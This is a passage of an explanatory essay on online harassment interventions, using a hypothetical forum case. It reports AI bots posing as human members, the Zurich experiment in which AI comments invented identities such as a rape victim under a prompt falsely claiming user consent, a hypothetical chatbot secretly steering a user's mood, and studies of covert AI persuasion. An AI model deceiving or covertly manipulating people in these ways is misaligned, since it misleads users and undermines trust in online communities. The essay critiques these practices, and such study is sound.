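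A moderator and the target both check an apology made through ApoloBot. That should stop sarcasm and further insults, but it won't reliably detect a polite lie. Remorse was also a poor guide to later behaviour in the chatbot study by Foote and colleagues.

Even an insincere apology can be useful. It puts on record that Colin was wrong, which may matter to Ruth if other members have been telling her she is too sensitive. But this won't help everyone. Schoenebeck and colleagues found that transgender participants considered a required apology less desirable, and suggest that an insincere one might add to the discrimination they already face.

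Language models make apologies easier to fake, and Colin could get a moving one in seconds. Doan and Seering suggest guiding harassers and letting them revise their apologies, since people who appeal against a ban often need several attempts too. A model could guide Colin by asking what he did, how it affected Ruth and what he will do differently, while leaving him to write the answers. He could still paste in another model's work, so moderators should judge him by his later posts. They could also let the mute run its full length whether he apologises or not, so that he can't shorten it with a fake apology.

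### The burden on the target

Even a sincere apology takes work from Ruth. She has to decide whether she wants one, write the request, wait, and judge the answer. One moderator in the ApoloBot study worried that targets might write something heartfelt and get silence or more abuse in return. If Ruth rejects the apology, Colin stays muted and may blame her.

Supporters of restorative justice reply that ordinary moderation gives targets no say, and that Ruth can stop whenever she likes. This is fair as long as she loses nothing by refusing. ApoloBot partly meets this condition, because the mute protects her whether or not she takes part. She would be safer still if Colin never learned that she had refused.

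Moderators could also invite Colin to write first, reject anything hostile, and only then ask Ruth whether she wants to see it. She would never have to ask for an apology that doesn't come, and she could wait until she felt ready. But Colin would be apologising without having heard from her what he did.

Xiao suggests a smaller first step, in which moderators who remove a post explain its effect on the target. Ruth would not have to do anything. They could tell Colin that insults like his make people afraid to post, without naming or quoting her. This might make him think, but if he has been trying to drive her away, he would also learn that he is succeeding.

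## When does helping a harasser become covert manipulation?

Helping a harasser becomes covert manipulation when the helper hides who is acting or why, and changes the person's behaviour by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness. A forum can warn Colin or offer him a counsellor without doing either. A bot that pretends to be a fellow member or a friendly chatbot that secretly manages his moods is harder to defend. Secret persuasion had little effect in the best long-term test, but that test was about political opinions, not aggression.

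### Four signs of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Others object that people can manipulate openly, for instance by making someone feel guilty. For the covert kind, four questions are useful:

- Does the person know who or what is influencing them?
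- Do they know the aim?
- Does the influence give them reasons to weigh, or does it get round their judgement?
- Does it exploit a weakness, such as loneliness or exhaustion?

Secrecy isn't enough on its own. An anonymous donor hides the source of a gift without manipulating anyone. Covert manipulation combines a hidden source or aim with a bypassed judgement or an exploited weakness. This is how some of a forum's options compare:

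| | Hidden source | Hidden aim | Bypassed judgement | Exploited weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule with a stated penalty | No | No | No | No |
| Open offer of help | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Bot disguised as a member | Yes | Partly | Partly | Possibly |
| Silent filtering | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Companion chatbot that secretly steers mood | No | Yes | Yes | Often |

If a forum publishes its rules, Colin can find out what will happen if he insults Ruth and decide for himself. An open offer of help also leaves the decision to him, unless the forum times it for when he is too desperate to refuse.

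Silent filtering hides a lot from Colin, but it mainly changes what other people see. It becomes manipulative if the forum uses it to change his behaviour. For example, moderators might let him see his own posts as normal, hoping he will sensibly conclude from this false evidence that nobody cares what he writes, and give up.

In 2012 Facebook tried to affect the moods of 689,003 users by secretly filtering some cheerful or gloomy posts out of their feeds for a week. Adam Kramer and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. The effect was tiny, but many users were furious about the attempt.

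A companion chatbot could go much further. Suppose the forum gives its members a chatbot to talk to about model railways. The forum has noticed that Colin posts his worst insults on lonely evenings, so on those evenings the chatbot keeps him talking, praises his layouts and changes the subject whenever he mentions Ruth. Colin knows he is talking to an AI, but not that it is steering him away from posting insults.

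Ruth might get fewer insults and Colin might enjoy the company. But he can't decide whether he wants this treatment, or notice if it harms him, perhaps by replacing his remaining friends. If he had asked the chatbot to keep him away from Ruth's posts when he was in a bad mood, the same conversations would be unobjectionable, because they would help him carry out his own decision.

Some interventions influence behaviour by helping people think. Twitter's prompt gave people a moment to reread a reply before sending it, and the boys in Chicago learned to question their first impression of a stranger.

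### Bots that pretend to be people

Bilewicz and colleagues tested a Reddit bot that posed as a fictional person. In *AI Policy and Practice*, Tempska introduces him as James Walker, a 43-year-old jazz fan. Reddit users took eight months to expose the bot. Some sent it private messages of thanks, and it was nominated to become a moderator of r/MensRights.

When James asked someone to stop insulting people, he was openly stating what his creators wanted. But one of his messages said that "most of us here express our points without hurtful language". From a member, this would be evidence about what other members think, but it came from a company's software and was written only because somebody hoped it would work. The disguise may therefore have affected how people judged the message, particularly since Munger's experiment suggests that the effect of a rebuke depends on who gives it.

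The bot built by Hemphill and colleagues made similar claims. One reply began, "I know what it's like to have someone get under your skin". Another said, "I love this sub when we stay friendly", as if the bot belonged to the forum. The researchers kept the bot out of forums that explicitly banned bots, and out of mental health forums after a trial run suggested that it would be unwelcome there.

The best defence of such bots is that they ask for very little. A harasser has no right to insult people undisturbed, and a polite request takes a few seconds of his time. If a disguise makes the request more effective, it might spare targets a lot of abuse. Police officers also go undercover to protect people from greater harm.

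But police forces have rules about when officers may do this, and courts can review what they did. A forum member who doesn't know that he has met a bot can't complain about it. The disguise also deceives everyone else who reads the thread, including people the software has wrongly accused of insulting someone. It deceives Ruth too, who might take comfort from wrongly believing that another member had stood up for her.

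Researchers tried a compromise in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). Their bots replied to conspiracy theorists on Reddit from accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots, but the replies themselves didn't mention this. The researchers acknowledge that some people may not have realised the accounts were bots, and recommend labelling them more clearly in future.

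Many of the counterspeech writers interviewed for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024) also feared that AI would make their replies seem insincere. The study concludes that a bot should clearly disclose that it isn't human. If disguised bots became common, Colin could dismiss any rebuke as automated, even a sincere one from another member.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known case of undisclosed AI on Reddit, which was unrelated to harassment, took place on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

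Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there from 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies. Another model compared them and chose one, which the researchers posted after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

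404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for this guesswork falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users knew nothing about the guesswork.

Many of the comments described invented lives. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists an AI posing as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, and 44% used a vivid example instead of evidence of how common something is. An AI model did most of this sorting. Two people checked a sample of its decisions about reasoning errors like this one and mostly agreed with it.

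People also argue from vivid examples, so that alone doesn't make a comment manipulative. The experiment's invented experiences are worse, because readers give a rape survivor's story weight when they believe it happened. The experiment hid the source of its comments and used false evidence, so it clearly fits the definition of covert manipulation, even though its targets had asked for counterarguments.

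The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, described it as "a decidedly human space" and replied that they would have refused permission. They complained to the university, asked it to apologise and tried to prevent publication. They also objected that the researchers had moved from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without asking the ethics commission again.

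At first, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but largely defended the project, saying that the study had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

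The university then told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first. The researchers decided not to publish.

Critics disagreed with the university about the experiment's harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

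Gilbert's question also applies to forums that want to reduce harassment. A hidden bot may make all the members more suspicious of one another, even if it does little harm to any one of them. Ruth might then doubt the people who support her.

### How strong is secret influence?

According to The Decoder, the Zurich team's personalised replies were its most successful, changing minds 18% of the time. That figure comes from a draft the researchers withdrew, and it counts people who said their view had changed on a forum designed for changing views. Experiments whose participants had agreed to take part provide better evidence.

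In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

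| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The shift of 1 point could easily be chance, and the shift of 0.034 was only just significant.

The secret arguments were weak partly because they were rare. Only 3.4% of conversations mentioned basic income, and 40% of people in the secret group never encountered it. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

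This doesn't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weaker. The open conversation was also longer and stayed on the subject, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. To isolate the effect of secrecy, they would have had to give two groups the same arguments and tell only one group the aim.

The secret group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Unlike users of r/changemyview, they also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

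A companion that steered Colin's mood might have more opportunities than one that had to wait for a rare topic, because he would bring his mood to every conversation. But it might not be able to use those opportunities to make him less aggressive.

A single conversation with an AI can change people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was human. The AI changed their views on British policies more than any of the human groups did, even after the debaters had trained against it.

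The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. Someone can therefore know that a message is meant to persuade them and still be unable to judge it properly. This is particularly worrying if we rely on people's own judgement to protect them.

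But among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing someone's opinion of harassment doesn't necessarily make them less aggressive. Colin may already agree that insulting people is wrong, as many of the Reddit users interviewed by Foote and colleagues did, but lose his temper anyway. Persuading him again would then change nothing. If he wants to hurt Ruth, a better argument for civility might not interest him.

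Hackenburg and colleagues also measured one kind of behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to canvassers who had worked with a firm that raised money for the charity. But this was a single decision made just after the conversation, whereas Colin would have to restrain himself every day for months to help Ruth. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no effect.

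### Does honesty make an intervention weaker?

If an intervention worked only while hidden, a forum would have to choose between being honest and being effective. Experiments suggest that an AI becomes only slightly less effective when it admits to being an AI, at least where people already suspect it, but can become much less effective when it reveals that it intends to persuade.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

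| What people were shown | Change in attitude, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without the AI label, which is probably why the label had no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels on written messages also made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of people believed the labels.

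Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the effect. This may exaggerate how much a forum would lose by being honest, because the notice also revealed that somebody had told the chatbot to hide its purpose, which would make anyone suspicious. A counselling chatbot that had never hidden anything could tell Colin that it was there to help him stop insulting people.

If honesty did halve the benefit of a chatbot, that would be a real loss for Ruth. But a forum that hid the aim would risk losing more than that if Colin found out. People who saw the instructions in the British experiment also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign.

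Being openly a bot may matter more in a public thread, where people expect to meet other members. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from two accounts, one that looked human and one that was clearly a bot. People were more likely to thank the account that looked human, but awards from neither account made them post more.

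When the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, winners posted slightly less over the next 12 hours than people who got no award. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference could be due to chance.

None of these experiments dealt with harassers. A forum could test the question directly by answering insults with the same message, choosing at random whether a labelled bot or a human moderator sends it, and then counting later insults. It wouldn't need to test a disguised bot unless it was willing to use one.

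### Is punishment more respectful than treatment?

Some philosophers object to the idea of treating wrongdoers, even openly. In 1949, the writer C. S. Lewis attacked what he called the humanitarian theory of punishment, which holds that society should punish people only to cure them or deter others, never because they deserve it. Lewis thought the theory sounded kind but was dangerous.

Lewis's argument starts from desert, meaning what a person deserves for what he did. Desert limits punishment, because anyone can ask whether a sentence is too harsh for the crime. A cure has no such limit, since it lasts until an expert decides the patient is better, and ordinary people can't easily challenge the expert. If the only aim is to deter others, the person punished need not be guilty, as long as the public thinks he is. Lewis feared being ruled by "omnipotent moral busybodies" who would never stop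 interfering, because their consciences approved.

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), the philosopher Herbert Morris went further and argued that wrongdoers have a right to be punished. Everyone benefits when people restrain themselves, so someone who breaks the rules takes an unfair advantage, and punishment removes that advantage. Morris then imagined a society that treats every offence as a symptom of disease. He argued that it no longer treats offenders as persons, because it responds to what is wrong with them rather than to what they chose.

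A week's suspension for insulting Ruth would satisfy both writers better than compulsory counselling. Colin would know what he did, how long the penalty lasts and how to appeal. If the forum instead banned him until a chatbot judged him cured, he would have to please it to return, and he might never get back in.

But this argument counts against compulsory treatment, not against an offer that Colin can refuse without getting a longer ban. The forum can suspend him for a fixed week because of what he did, and separately offer him someone to talk to.

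A few philosophers defend moral improvement without consent. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that technology would soon let small groups kill enormous numbers of people. They thought that if drugs or other biological methods could safely make people more moral, everyone should have to use them. Parker Crutchfield added in 2019 that such a compulsory programme should be secret. He compared it to public health measures and argued that a secret programme would interfere less with people's freedom and treat them more equally than an open one.

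The argument depends on a method that works, is safe and prevents a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that a chatbot reliably makes harassers less aggressive, and insults on a railway forum are far less harmful than mass murder. Secrecy also removes an important safeguard. If the treatment made Colin worse, he couldn't report the problem, because he wouldn't know he was being treated.

A better reply from defenders of treatment is that threats bend the will too. Threatening Colin with a ban only makes him afraid of losing his account, without showing him why Ruth deserves respect. The philosopher Hegel complained that deterring people with threats is like raising a stick to a dog. Defenders can ask why a threat should be more respectful than a kind word from a chatbot that doesn't explain itself.

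Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers one answer by distinguishing coercion, which takes away some of a person's options, from manipulation, which interferes with how he chooses among them. Threatening a ban discourages Colin from insulting Ruth, but he can still understand the threat, think it unjust and argue against it, whereas he can't argue against an influence he doesn't know about.

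This is a good reason to prefer open methods, but it doesn't show that punishment is better than help. Like a ban, honest counselling leaves Colin free to disagree, and it takes away fewer of his options. Openness also doesn't excuse everything, since a permanent ban for one rude word could do him more harm than a secret attempt to cheer him up.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend small changes that steer people's choices, but argue that a government should reject any such policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend in public. A forum could apply the same test to the ways it steers its members. It could easily announce that it sends people a private message after an insult, but it would have trouble announcing that it had made up a member who likes jazz.

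### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers a system only if it meets several conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
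4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

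The harm condition excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. If the railway chatbot secretly calmed Colin down and he stopped insulting Ruth, it might meet the first three conditions, but significant harm would be hard to show. If it encouraged his grudge until he threatened her, the harm to Ruth would count, because the law protects other people as well as the user.

The Act's disclosure rule is easier to break because a violation doesn't require harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that, since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. A new version of James Walker, built to pass as human, would probably break the rule if it replied to people in the EU.

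But the rule doesn't require a chatbot to reveal its aim, the information that made a difference in their experiment. A companion could say it is an AI and still quietly manage Colin's mood. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest learning from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose whom to target. They also want outsiders to be able to check what a company says about its chatbot's purpose, since the company could lie.

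Jaidka and Ahmed think disclosure alone won't be enough. They want independent auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible, for instance by claiming personal experience. An audit might catch a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI but still tells Colin it knows how divorce feels.

### Guessing who is unhappy

A forum that wanted to help unhappy harassers might use AI to find them. It could scan Colin's posts for signs of depression and send him a different message from the one it sends to someone who seems to enjoy cruelty. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban only covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, not from what someone writes.

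The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a bigger obstacle. It gives special protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes sensitive information that can be inferred from other data. A forum that labels Colin as depressed would therefore usually need his explicit consent or another narrow legal exception. The exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves might apply if Colin writes that he has depression. It would not cover a guess that software makes from his late-night posts, because he has not made that information public.

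Companies have taken this seriously. In 2017, when Facebook expanded a system that scanned posts for signs of suicide risk, it left out the EU.

Such guesses would also often be wrong. As with hate speech, even fairly accurate software can flag more people wrongly than rightly when most people don't have what it is looking for. Most of the depressed members it correctly identified would probably never have harassed anyone.

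Even a correct guess about how someone is feeling can be dangerous if a harasser learns it. In 2014, the British charity Samaritans released an app that scanned tweets by people a user followed and alerted the user if one of them seemed to be struggling. The people who wrote the tweets hadn't agreed to this. Critics pointed out that a harasser could use the app to learn when his target was struggling, and Samaritans suspended it within two weeks.

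A forum can avoid the problem by adding the same offer of help to every notice it sends about a removed insult, whether the author seems lonely, furious or amused. Colin could then decide for himself whether he needs help, and nobody would have to guess at a diagnosis from his posts.
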